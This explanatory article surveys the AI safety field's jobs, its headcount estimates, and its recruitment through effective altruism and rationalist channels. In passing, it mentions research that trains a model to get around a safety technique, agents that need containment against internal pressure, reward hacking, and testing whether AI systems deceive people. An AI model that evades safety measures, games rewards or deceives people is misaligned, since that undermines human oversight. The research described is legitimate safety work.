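# Who works on AI safety: the field's professional backgrounds, and whether its lack of operational experience matters

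## What is AI safety work, and what does "operational experience" mean?

AI safety work aims to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. It includes technical research, much of it on alignment, which means making AI systems pursue what people intend. It also includes AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, policies and institutions that direct how people build and use AI. Some people in the field work at frontier AI companies, the firms that train the most capable general models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Others work at universities, nonprofits and government bodies.

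AI safety is a small, young field. It grew up largely around effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and the rationalist community, which formed around the website LessWrong and worried about advanced AI early. Because the field did not grow out of aviation, oil refining or nuclear power, people often complain that it lacks "operational experience". Whether the complaint is fair depends on what work people in the field do and what their critics mean by "operational".

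### A working week

Technical researchers mostly run experiments or do mathematics. *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the careers-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, places the work on a spectrum from empirical (experiments on current models) to theoretical (conceptual and mathematical reasoning about how future systems might behave). Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* lists examples of empirical projects. In one, the researcher trains a language model to get around a technique meant to keep models safe, then measures how well it succeeds. In another, AI systems debate each other, in the hope that a person can tell which side won even when the question is too hard for that person to answer alone.

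An older LessWrong post, *What is it like doing AI safety work?*, gives some idea of how researchers spend their days. On an empirical day, one researcher spent about six hours coding, one hour reading and one or two hours in conversation. On theory days, he split his time roughly equally between reading, writing and thinking.

An evaluator tests what a model can do and how it tends to behave, sometimes before the public can use it. METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, describes the job in *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The evaluator connects a model to software that lets it act as an agent, such as by running commands and editing files, and gives it a batch of tasks. The evaluator then checks the results closely, because a failed task may mean either that the model could not do it or that the test setup broke. Next, the evaluator makes graphs and writes up the results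 for regulators, the public, and the "system card" that a company publishes with a new model. An evaluator may run several evaluations at once and have to keep different company contacts informed about each.

Policy analysts work on rules. In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) mention a proposal for a licensing regime based on training compute, the amount of calculation that goes into making a model. An analyst could spend a week turning that proposal into something a legislature could pass and an agency could enforce. They would have to work out where to set the threshold, who measures the compute, what a company must show to get a licence, and how to stop it from splitting one large training run into two small ones. The result would be a memo or a draft clause, along with a list of people who object to it.

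In the job posting *Platform Engineer, Application Security*, the nonprofit METR seeks an engineer to build the isolation, network limits and permissions that contain the AI agents it tests. These agents write and run their own code, sometimes for days, and some are early versions of unreleased models. The engineer also fixes known flaws in the codebase and controls what both staff and agents can access. METR expects pressure from "external actors and internal agents" and asks for at least seven years of experience in security, software development or a related field.

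Other staff keep the organisation running. Forethought, a nonprofit of 15 staff that studies how humanity might handle the arrival of very advanced AI, advertised such a job in *Operations Associate / Manager* in the summer of 2026. The duties were payroll, bookkeeping, grant reports, staff visas, IT and cybersecurity, the office in Oxford, and the logistics of a quarterly research retreat. Forethought thought the post could suit an excellent new graduate. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, advertised a similar mix of duties in *Operations Manager* (2026). People in the field often call someone in this kind of non-research role a "generalist".

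### Safety engineering and AI safety

Safety engineering is the discipline of finding, estimating and reducing the ways a system can cause harm. It is much older than AI safety and has a track record. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, gives the 2022 fatality risk on commercial jets as 0.11 per million flights. At that rate, a person taking one flight a day would fly for about 25,000 years, on average, before being in a fatal accident.

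In safety engineering, risk combines how often a harm occurs with how severe it is, so the same scale can cover a reactor meltdown and a car crash. Tolerable risk is the level that society accepts in a given setting, and it differs between an airliner and the same aircraft in military use. A system counts as safe once its risk falls below the tolerable level, even though some risk remains.

How do engineers get there? Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, lay out eight steps, and an autopilot shows how they fit together:

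1. Engineers describe the environment: the aircraft, the weather, the sensors and the ways those sensors fail.
2. They state what the autopilot must do, such as hold altitude within some range.
3. They look for circumstances in which doing it could hurt someone. The nose might pitch down without a command.
4. They write safety requirements, for instance that no single fault may lead to a catastrophe.
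5. They check that those requirements deal with every hazard on the list.
6. They specify how the autopilot will work.
7. They build it and verify that it meets the specification and the safety requirements.
8. They assemble the argument that all of this is enough.

The process repeats. If the team adds a fire suppression system to protect the electronics bay, somebody then has to ask what happens if that system fails.

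The argument in the last step is called a safety case. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and it helps an authority decide whether the aircraft may enter service. The safety case has to show that the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after engineers have accounted for all the protective measures, is tolerable.

AI safety shares safety engineering's aim of preventing harm, and some of its methods would be familiar to an aircraft engineer. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that work on how models cope with unfamiliar or hostile inputs resembles reliability engineering, and that studying how a system picks up the wrong goal in training is a form of hazard analysis. But plenty of AI safety work has no counterpart in safety engineering. Philosophical arguments about why a very capable agent might seek power use none of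 the eight steps, nor do licensing proposals. Many AI safety researchers also use the term "safety" mainly for catastrophes that future systems might cause, whereas safety engineers include individual injuries.

The shared word "safety" causes the most confusion over intention. Alignment is about whether a system does what people want, but for a safety engineer, a system that does what people want can still be dangerous. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. A system requirement states what somebody wants the car to do, such as move into the correct lane before a turn. A safety requirement is that the car shall not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than two metres per second squared. A car can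 meet the first requirement and still run a cyclist off the road. The paper places alignment with the system requirements, so on its account even a perfectly aligned system would still need safety engineering.

The AI community also uses "safety" to include security, which older usage treats separately. In the classical usage that Bloomfield and Rushby follow, safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) cites the *International AI Safety Report*, which counts keeping AI from "being used for nefarious purposes" as part of safety. So METR's security engineer works in AI safety, though by the older usage much of her job is security. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) goes further, arguing that the meanings of "safety" in AI seldom overlap with its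 meaning in safety-critical fields and may contradict it.

This makes it easy to misread a CV, because thirty years in safety and three years in AI safety can be experience in different kinds of work. Similarly, someone who says "AI safety needs more safety people" might be calling for more alignment researchers, or complaining that the field has hardly any safety engineers.

### Three kinds of operational experience

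"Operational" is also ambiguous. The Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit through which AI companies work together on safety, asks for "strong operational experience" in its advertisement for an *Operations Manager*, and lists human resources, organisational processes, efficiency and financial management. The same phrase could describe the very different experience of someone who has run the night shift at a refinery, or of an engineer who is on call for failures in a bank's payment system.

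**Hazardous-industry experience** means having kept dangerous physical systems safe, for example in refineries, aviation, nuclear power or spaceflight. It most obviously prepares people for hazard analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby say that good safety requirements are extremely difficult to write and that hazard analysis is even harder; software can automate some of the checks, but the process as a whole depends on human skill and experience. An AI company might need similar work before it lets an agent work inside its own network. Somebody would have to list the ways the agent, the staff and the network could together cause harm, and then make sure that no single failure can cause the worst of them.

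**Production engineering experience** means having built, secured and run large software systems that people depend on. METR (2026) advertised for an infrastructure engineer with at least eight years of experience on cloud systems, to look after a platform that runs many thousands of isolated software containers at once. In that time an engineer learns, among other things, to ask what a component does when it breaks. METR (2026) has also published an account of two security incidents. In one, a researcher put a web application online behind a login, and a flaw in the application silently switched the login off. An outsider got in and stole a key to publicly available AI models. Heavy use of the key did not stand out because METR's evaluations constantly produce heavy use, and there was no way to put a spending limit on the key. METR believes that the intruder reached no sensitive information.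 People who run production systems learn early, often from their own mistakes, to make a login block access when it fails and to set an alarm for unusual spending.

**Institutional experience** means having managed organisations or worked inside government, regulation or large companies. The National Academies describe setting a tolerable level of risk as a matter for dialogue among engineers, corporations, regulators and the public, and calculation alone can't produce the number. A former regulator has a fair idea of who has to agree, in what order, and which objection is likely to block the draft. The Frontier Model Forum's "operational experience" also belongs here, as managerial experience. The category is broad enough to include both a ministry official and a start-up's head of personnel, though either might struggle in the other's job.

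One person can have more than one kind of operational experience, so any count of people with each kind should allow for overlap. An engineer who maintained flight-control software arguably has both hazardous-industry and production experience, and an aviation inspector arguably has both hazardous-industry and institutional experience.

### One complaint, three claims

"The field lacks operational experience" is therefore three claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false. A field that recruited only from large software companies would have plenty of production engineers but perhaps nobody who had worked in a control room. One staffed by retired civil servants would understand how government works but might leave its servers open to the internet. Evidence about one kind of experience is also of little use in judging the others. Hiring a hundred engineers to keep an AI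 company's services running doesn't address a critic's worry about hazard analysis, and a stolen key doesn't show that anybody needed a nuclear engineer.

The first question about each kind of experience is whether it is scarce. Answering it takes more than a headcount of staff, because scarcity also depends on how many posts require the experience and how much of it organisations can hire from outside. After its incidents, METR had a security consultancy check its findings and do further testing, and it also hired a security lead. A survey of METR's employees in the spring would have missed the consultants. Averages can also mislead, since a kind of experience may be plentiful at two large companies and absent from the nonprofits that check their models.

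The other question is whether more operational experience would change outcomes. Its scarcity doesn't settle that, because a field can lack experience it doesn't need. A theorist who proves results about hypothetical learning algorithms would probably gain little from five years of work on an oil platform. An engineer who contains untrusted agents does work close to running production systems, so production experience is directly relevant. The value of experience with hazard analysis is harder to judge, because engineers developed the method for machines whose workings they could specify, and Bloomfield and Rushby note that nobody understands in that much detail how a learned model works. Anyone who thinks more experience would help ought to be able to name a decision that an experienced person would have made differently, and say what harm that would have prevented.

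## How many people work on AI safety, and who employs them?

About 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety in September 2025, according to the most detailed public count. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) listed the field's organisations and estimated the number of staff at each. More than half of the people he counted worked at nonprofits, and about a tenth at frontier AI companies. The total is uncertain, though. He estimated only 400 three years earlier, and people who define the field more broadly now put the total at several thousand.

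### How the count works

McAleese found organisations through web searches and Google's AI tool Gemini Deep Research, then visited their websites. Ryan Kidd of MATS, a nonprofit that trains alignment researchers, shared data with him. For each organisation, McAleese checked the team page, LinkedIn, and who was publishing what, then settled on a number, which he describes as an intuitive guess.

He counted in full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two researchers who each spend half their working week on AI safety count as one. The unit matters most at large employers where only some people work on the subject. For companies such as Google DeepMind, he relied on research agendas and published papers, and included teams that work full time on technical safety or on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. For broad policy institutes, he guessed what fraction of the staff to include.

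His first version had 620 active technical FTEs and 489 non-technical ones, the latter mostly in policy, governance and advocacy. A reader then noticed that Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, was on the technical list twice. He merged the two rows, and the corrected version has 604 technical FTEs. Sorting his rows by type of employer gives this:

| Employer | Technical FTEs | Non-technical FTEs | Total | Share |
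|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofits and independent researchers | 254 | 331 | 585 | 54% |
| Universities | 136 | 53 | 189 | 17% |
| Government bodies | 51 | 85 | 136 | 12% |
| Frontier AI companies | 90 | 20 | 110 | 10% |
| Other companies | 73 | 0 | 73 | 7% |
| **All** | **604** | **489** | **1,093** | **100%** |

The nonprofit category includes two Chinese institutes with ties to the state and a combined 15 FTEs, and the university category includes a Harvard student group. These three could be classified differently, but moving them would barely change the shares.

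Three bodies make up nearly all of the government row. The UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models, has 75 FTEs across the two lists, the EU's AI Office has 50, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation has 10. These round numbers are McAleese's guesses at how many people work on AI safety, not payroll figures.

Most of the other employers are tiny. Of the 66 technical organisations still active on the corrected list, 38 have five FTEs or fewer. About 40% of everyone in the count worked at an organisation that started in 2023 or later. A group of five people seldom has a finance director or a head of personnel, and a two-year-old group has had little time to produce one. If experienced managers are scarce in the field, one reason may be that few of its employers have had a post for them.

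The lists are less useful for showing what work people do, because each organisation gets a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's technical FTEs count as interpretability, even though the company advertises for other kinds of alignment research. MATS and Constellation, a shared research centre in Berkeley, add 38 "technical" FTEs, but much of their work is running programmes for researchers. Only five organisations, with 21 FTEs in all, are categorised as "AI security". That figure leaves out some people with production engineering experience, such as METR's security engineers, who are counted among its 31 evaluation staff.

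### How fast is the field growing?

McAleese's figures show growth from 400 to 1,100 FTEs in three years, or about 40% a year, but the curve he fitted to his technical data rises by only 21% a year. The gap has several causes.

The simplest explanation is that the 40% growth rate covers the whole field, while the 21% covers only technical work. Technical FTEs roughly doubled, from 300 to 604, or 26% a year. Non-technical FTEs grew faster, from 100 to 489, or 70% a year, which raised the overall rate.

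The curve also covers fifteen years instead of three, and an assumption about the early years makes growth look slower than it was. McAleese knew each organisation's size in 2025 but not in earlier years, so he assumed it had been that size since its founding. Google DeepMind, for example, has 30 technical safety FTEs on the list, so he counted 30 in 2010, the year it opened. This gave the whole technical field 50 FTEs in 2010 and 56 in 2015. One reader who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people doing such research, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Growth from 56 to 604 FTEs in ten years is 27% a year, but it rises to 35% if the starting figure is 30.

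In his 2022 analysis, he had instead assumed that each organisation grew steadily from its founding to its current size. The resulting curve rose by 28% a year and predicted 484 technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the 604 he later found.

The 40% has a problem of its own, which is that the two totals come from different lists. Some of the people who appear for the first time in 2025 were already doing the work in 2022, at organisations that McAleese had not yet found or had chosen to leave out. The 2025 list allows a rough check. Adding up only the organisations that existed in 2022, each at its 2025 size, gives 680 FTEs for that year instead of 400:

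| | 2022, as counted then | 2022, from the 2025 list | 2025 | Yearly growth from the 2022 count | Yearly growth within the 2025 list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 386 | 604 | 26% | 16% |
| Non-technical | 100 | 294 | 489 | 70% | 18% |
| Total | 400 | 680 | 1,093 | 40% | 17% |

The last column is too low because it leaves out all hiring by organisations that already existed, some of which hired a lot. The 40% figure is too high because it counts everyone discovered late as a new recruit. The true rate for the whole field over those three years is probably between the two. The apparent jump in non-technical work from 100 to 489 looks especially doubtful, since about half of it comes from organisations that already existed in 2022.

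McAleese also found evidence of growth in governance research on Google Scholar, where 45 researchers listed "AI governance" as an interest in 2022 and over 300 did in 2025. But adding an interest to a profile is easy, and a fashionable term attracts people who were already studying technology policy under another name.

### Where the count is wrong

Readers who knew particular organisations corrected some numbers up and others down. Among the upward corrections, someone who works at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, put its size at about 18 FTEs rather than 10. Another reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 on the technical list.

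The count may also be too high for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, which it put at 25 FTEs. A member of the centre's staff replied that it covers a wide range of ethics and humanities topics, and that perhaps a quarter of its people, or about six, worked on the risks of very advanced AI. In 2022, after a similar exchange with a reader, McAleese had put the centre at four. The recorded figure therefore grew about sixfold in three years, though the number of people there who work on the subject may hardly have changed.

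His definition of AI safety work broadened between the two counts. In 2022 he counted work meant to reduce existential risk from AI, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. By 2025 he also counted work on AI misuse and a good deal of general AI policy. The later list gives 15 FTEs each to the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, which work largely on AI's current effects on society. Including them is reasonable, but the 2022 figure would have to include them too for the two totals to be comparable.

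It is harder to estimate how many people the count leaves out. The technical list has only one group in China, at Peking University, and a reader pointed out that many others are missing, including some with "AI safety" in their names. Most university initiatives that call their work "responsible AI" are also missing, as are most academics who work on AI safety more or less full time but don't belong to an organisation with that label. The same reader suggested describing the result as the number of people working at AI safety organisations. McAleese agreed that he had measured this and was using it as a proxy for the size of the field.

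McAleese's 2025 count of technical researchers is probably too low, since it is missing Chinese and academic groups, but it would take better evidence to show that the true number is twice as high. Another reader tried to estimate the undercount from McAleese's upward revisions to earlier years. His 2022 data implied fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and his 2025 data imply more than 100. The reader argued that if McAleese is always a few years late in finding people, the current figure is probably too low by 50 to 100%, which would put the technical field at between 900 and 1,200 FTEs. But part of the increase comes from the switch to constant sizes, which raises the estimate for every early year even if no more people have been found.

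### Four hundred, or a few thousand?

Other published totals differ mostly in whom they include. In January 2023 a LessWrong post, *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, gave a figure of about 400 people working directly on preventing an AI-related existential catastrophe, about three quarters of them in technical research. This estimate was uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of 200 to 1,000. 80,000 Hours also estimated that about 800 more people worked in complementary roles, though it was very unsure of this. Together, the two groups come to about 1,200 people in early 2023, more than McAleese found two and a half years later.

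An earlier 80,000 Hours estimate of about 300 people relied on AI Watch, Issa Rice's database of people and organisations. The database lists 363 people at OpenAI regardless of what they work on, so counting by employer can badly overstate how many people work on AI safety. About 90% of its roughly 9,000 positions have no entry for how they relate to AI safety, and Rice warns that a listing mostly shows that someone is associated with the community. A reader of McAleese's 2022 count also complained that the database left out several well-known alignment researchers and whole organisations.

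The highest recent figure comes from people who run training programmes in the field. In April 2026, while announcing a new residency for generalists, they wrote that "a few thousand researchers" work on AI safety, along with a few hundred people in non-research roles. They didn't explain how they reached these numbers. If McAleese's technical total from seven months earlier was even roughly right, ordinary hiring cannot explain the difference.

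Counting heads instead of FTEs, and including people in training, might account for it. The same organisers expected research fellowships to train more than 2,000 people during 2026. If 2,000 fellows each spend three months on a programme, they amount to only 500 FTEs over the year, and some will leave the field afterwards. "Researchers" may also include doctoral students, academics who publish one safety paper a year, and company staff who spend part of their time on safety. All of them contribute something, but a head of research trying to fill a vacancy would not count them as several thousand available candidates.

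The organisers' smaller figure matters more for the question of experience. They estimate that the field has roughly ten researchers for each person who manages programmes, recruits or runs an organisation. McAleese's split between technical and non-technical work cannot confirm this, because his non-technical category consists largely of policy researchers and advocates, and it counts a think-tank analyst together with the person who runs the think tank's payroll. A proper estimate of how many people in AI safety have institutional experience would have to start from job titles and careers, which none of these counts does.

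Nobody seems to have repeated McAleese's estimate for 2026. At the end of April that year, a review of what the field had published about its own hiring still listed a reliable headcount as missing. If the field kept growing at 17% to 40% a year, his method would give between 1,280 and 1,530 FTEs for September 2026. This extrapolation has all the weaknesses of his original estimate.

### Safety staff inside the AI companies

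The row for the frontier companies is the least certain in the first table. They don't publish how many people work on safety, and in early 2026 they declined to tell a journalist. So for *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) turned to Glass.ai, a London firm that gathers business data from public sources. According to the longer text of her column, published in Mint as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, the firm searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other pages for people who do safety-related work at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. It found 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or just over 3%.

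McAleese had 105 FTEs for the same companies six months earlier, and none for xAI. At Anthropic, Glass.ai found 119 people where he had 40. Some of the gap may be new hiring, but most of it probably comes from Glass.ai's broader definition of safety work. Glass.ai included people who keep AI systems secure, people who try to stop chatbots from harming users' mental health, fellows on temporary contracts, and participants in "bug bounties", who are often outsiders paid for reporting flaws. With Glass.ai's 373 in place of his 105, McAleese's total would rise to about 1,360, and the frontier companies' share would go from 10% to 28%. The claim that most of the field works at nonprofits therefore depends on a narrow definition of safety work at companies.

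OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all told Olson that the numbers were too low. Anthropic said that safety was part of the work of all its key teams, and that 119 "materially understates" how many of its people spend their days reducing risks from advanced AI. This is partly plausible, because an engineer who builds monitoring into a product does safety work whatever her job title, and a search for safety-related profiles could easily miss her. But the companies again declined to give their own figures, so an outsider can't tell whether the right number for Anthropic is 150 or 500.

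The companies as a whole have clearly grown very fast. Pasricha, in *Pro Weekly*, a newsletter from The Information, reported that Anthropic went from 85 employees to 300 in one year, apparently 2023, and that OpenAI went from 375 to 770 between February and the time he wrote. One reader of McAleese's count cited about 300 employees at OpenAI in 2021 and about 3,000 in 2025, growth of nearly 80% a year. The same reader guessed that the number of people making AI more capable was growing by 30 to 40% a year across the industry, somewhat faster than technical safety research. The safety figures are so uncertain that either group could be growing faster across the field as a whole. At OpenAI, safety research has more clearly grown more slowly, since McAleese put the company's technical safety researchers at 10 in 2022 and 15 in 2025.

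These headcounts also leave out most of the companies' production engineering experience, because hardly any of the thousands of employees who build and secure their widely used services count as safety staff. A company can therefore employ many people who know how large systems fail but have few of them on its safety team. Whether that is a problem depends on who designs the containment for a risky experiment, and on whether the engineers who run the company's servers see the design before the experiment starts.

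## How did effective altruism and the rationalist community shape who joined?

Many of the people who now work on AI safety came to it before 2023 through effective altruism or the rationalist community. These communities recruited through blogs, student societies, careers advice and short training programmes, and for years they also supplied much of the field's money. Their channels were good at finding students who enjoyed abstract argument, but seldom reached people halfway through a career at a refinery or in a bank's data centre.

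### A blog and an Oxford institute

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. By MIRI's account, he realised within about three years that giving such an AI humane values would be a problem in itself, and the institute moved most of its research to that problem. From 2006 he wrote a long series of blog posts on reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI, and LessWrong grew out of them. He also wrote a book-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. According to Transformer's 2025 article *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, many prominent researchers credit his writing with their decision to join the field.

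MIRI also recruited from among its readers. Between 2013 and 2018 it ran workshops on the mathematics of alignment and paid for groups elsewhere to hold their own. In July 2015 the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, ran a three-week summer programme for MIRI, which Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Center for Applied Rationality* describes as fairly successful at recruiting staff. That year the centre also received a grant recommendation of $111,757 for a workshop for "45 of the most promising AI students".

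So MIRI reached people who were willing to read a very long text about how to think and were able to do mathematics, some of them still at school. A process engineer could read the blog as easily as anyone else, but she would have had little use for her professional knowledge when working on the workshop problems.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford in 2005, recruited academics instead. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is an insider's history of the institute. FHI's researchers came from philosophy, computer science, mathematics and economics, and in the early years it could pay only three of them besides Bostrom. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. While he was writing it, FHI hired its first two technical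 AI safety researchers.

University rules further limited whom FHI could hire. It belonged to the philosophy faculty, and Sandberg recalls that it was nearly impossible to hire senior people from other disciplines, or anyone without a conventional academic career. FHI could hardly have hired a retired reactor inspector, for example. It also found that job applicants were often too absorbed in narrow topics, so in 2018 it began a two-year programme to train promising young researchers itself.

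FHI did have one long collaboration with professionals who manage risk. From 2013 to 2016 the reinsurer Amlin gave it £0.9 million, about a fifth of FHI's income up to 2016. Amlin wanted to know whether insurers who all relied on the same imperfect catastrophe models could cause one another to fail. The work produced a scoring system for that kind of risk, but Sandberg says the project wasn't a natural fit for FHI, and another collaboration at Oxford took it over. By then FHI was turning its attention to AI.

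### Machine-learning researchers, from about 2015

More machine-learning researchers began to take part around 2015. *Activism by the AI Community* (2020) mentions an open letter calling for safe and beneficial AI, which over 8,000 people signed, and a set of principles from a January 2017 conference at Asilomar, which several thousand AI researchers signed. Signing didn't require working on safety, and one reader of McAleese's headcount remembered at most 30 people doing technical AI safety research in 2015.

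*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was probably the more useful document for a working researcher. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents it as the step that turned philosophers' worries into a technical agenda. *Concrete Problems* set out five problems, including reward hacking (a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted) and safe exploration (a system learns by trial and error without doing damage). A doctoral student could choose one, run an experiment and publish the result. FHI's staff also started publishing at AI conferences, partly because practitioners doubted that there was any science in the subject.

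Most AI researchers stayed away from AI safety. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher, compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone is "trying to recruit you to their religion". *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that when Vael Gates interviewed nearly 100 researchers about AI safety, only 39% had heard of AI alignment.

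The same analysis includes evidence that suggests junior researchers were easier to persuade. In a 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers, those with five years of experience or less rated the risks of human-level AI higher than more experienced researchers did. Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, noticed the same difference after talking to more than 100 academics. Neither the survey nor his conversations were a controlled study, and people who sympathize with a cause don't necessarily work on it. Still, if junior researchers are more receptive, an appeal to everyone in machine learning will bring in mostly junior people. Most engineers who run power stations or payment systems don't attend machine-learning conferences, so they never heard the appeal.

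### One main funder

Most of the institutions discussed here came to depend on Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker with strong ties to effective altruism. By July 2022 it had given MIRI over $14.7 million, compared with about $1.6 million from two smaller funds, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Sandberg believes the donation behind the 2018 grant was the largest the philosophy faculty had ever received, but much of it went unspent because the faculty couldn't handle the hiring and then froze hiring altogether. Another large funder, the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried's Future Fund, appeared in 2022 but dissolved after his exchange, FTX, went bankrupt.

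Coefficient Giving has spent heavily on recruitment. One of its three main AI teams works on "capacity building", which means bringing people into the field and training them. A member of that team explained its work in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* in March 2026. The team had 11 staff, about a third of the organisation's AI grantmakers, and gave away over $150 million in 2025. It has funded MATS, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and many university groups.

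The argument for this spending is that someone who devotes her career to AI safety can nearly double her contribution by persuading an equally talented friend to do the same, if this takes little of her time. *Now what?*, a LessWrong post about field-building, points out that if everyone followed this advice, nobody would do the actual work. The post also describes the typical recruiter's hope as getting "two other people like me" into the field. This affects who joins, because the friends whom a 21-year-old computer science student can persuade are mostly students of about the same age, many of them in computer science.

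### Student groups, careers advice and fellowships

The best data on how people entered come from a survey that the capacity-building team ran in 2023. It asked 329 people to name the four most important influences on their careers, without prompting them with a list. The most common answers, with some of the less common ones for comparison, were:

| Influence | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
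| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| Will MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| Peter Singer's writing | 14 | 4% |
| Nick Bostrom's writing | 12 | 4% |
| Toby Ord's writing | 12 | 4% |
| MATS, under its earlier name | 6 | 2% |

Overall, 60% named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding at the time. This figure needs careful interpretation. The team found its respondents ad hoc, partly through the same organisations that recruit people. Respondents knew who was asking, which may have brought the funder's grantees to mind. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* cites it as a survey of people in the AI safety field, which is slightly imprecise, because it covered work on global catastrophic risks in general and included people who had not yet started such work.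 The survey also mostly captured influences from 2020 to 2022, so it can't show how people who joined after ChatGPT entered the field.

For these reasons, 60% is probably too high for AI safety as a whole. The full list has 27 rows, and none is a professional society or an employer in a hazardous industry. Such routes may still have existed, since the list leaves out personal answers such as "my partner", and someone who moved from an airline might never have received the survey. But if many people had come that way, funder staff whose job was to find them would presumably have noticed.

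The post also tells the stories of nine people, hand-picked by the author's own account, who all came across effective altruism, the rationalists or the idea of AI risk while at school or university. Neel Nanda, now at Google DeepMind, discovered LessWrong at 14 through the Harry Potter story. He went to a rationality summer camp at 17 or 18, then joined the effective altruism group at Cambridge. He expected to go into finance, but a call with 80,000 Hours in his second year convinced him that he could try AI safety without committing to it for life, and put him in touch with people doing the work. He nearly accepted a trading firm's offer, but instead took three research internships in a row and then a job at Anthropic. A student considering an aircraft maker's graduate scheme rather than a trading firm might have joined a different kind of student society.

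Hobbhahn, who started a few years later than Nanda, received a copy of *Superintelligence* in his first week at university in 2015. He took degrees in cognitive science, computer science and machine learning to prepare, and got a personal grant to do research on the side. He paused his doctorate and joined MATS in early 2023. There he developed the plan for Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems deceive people, and met some of its first staff. He says the grant mattered because it ended his worries about whether the move was financially responsible. A modest grant can do that for a student with few obligations, but a senior engineer with a mortgage would need much more money.

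After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, far more people wanted to join. Transformer reported that applications to MATS grew about twentyfold in three years, making it nearly as hard to get into as Harvard. The Coefficient Giving post suggests that newcomers now more often discover AI safety directly, without passing through effective altruism first. This widened the range of beliefs among applicants more than the range of careers, because many newcomers still had to enter through a competitive research fellowship.

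### How small biases compound

These recruiters could produce a young field without preferring young people, because newcomers usually had to pass through several stages, and each one was somewhat easier for a student.

Newcomers first hear the argument through university groups, long blogs and science-fictional stories, which reach people with free evenings. The argument is abstract and concerns machines that don't yet exist, so it tends to attract people who like ideas. Newcomers then join a reading group or go on a weekend retreat, where they make friends who take the subject seriously. Several of the nine people in the Coefficient Giving post thought these friendships were decisive. A fellowship or internship lasting some months follows. Two of the nine took time off university to work at Redwood Research, a nonprofit in Berkeley, which would be hard for someone running a department.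 Fellows work under researchers and learn to produce research, so they finish with research to show. Finally, organisations hire from the people they have met.

Suppose 100 students and 100 mid-career professionals hear the argument, and recruitment then has four stages: joining a group, going to a retreat, doing a fellowship and getting hired. At each stage, half of the remaining students continue but only a quarter of the professionals. With these invented rates, about six students and fewer than one professional get hired, so 94% of recruits are former students. Repeated selection has turned a twofold disadvantage at each stage into a sixteenfold one overall. In reality, the two groups weren't the same size at the start, because student groups reached hardly any professionals.

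Finally, people recruited this way go on to help recruit the next group. One of the nine took over the Harvard AI safety group that had recruited him. Ryan Kidd went through an early version of MATS, sent its organisers a document on how to improve it, and now directs it. Two others became grantmakers at Coefficient Giving. They know from experience that student groups and fellowships work for people like themselves, but they have had much less chance to learn what would persuade a 45-year-old safety engineer.

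This kind of selection reduces hazardous-industry experience the most, because that experience takes years in a plant or a cockpit and can't be gained on a fellowship. The effect on production engineering experience is probably weaker, since plenty of software engineers read LessWrong. The effect on institutional experience is somewhere in between. A few of FHI's junior researchers gained a little institutional experience on secondment to government, where they advised on technology policy.

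### What insiders thought of the movement

In 2023 Justen, Base and Li, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, surveyed AI safety experts about the field's relationship with effective altruism. They wrote to 54 people at organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind, MIRI and Open Philanthropy, and 19 replied. A majority thought that most effective altruism-branded organisations should drop the brand if they wanted to contribute to AI safety. Respondents were evenly split on whether people outside the movement who did important AI safety work viewed it favourably or unfavourably, and several thought those people were neutral.

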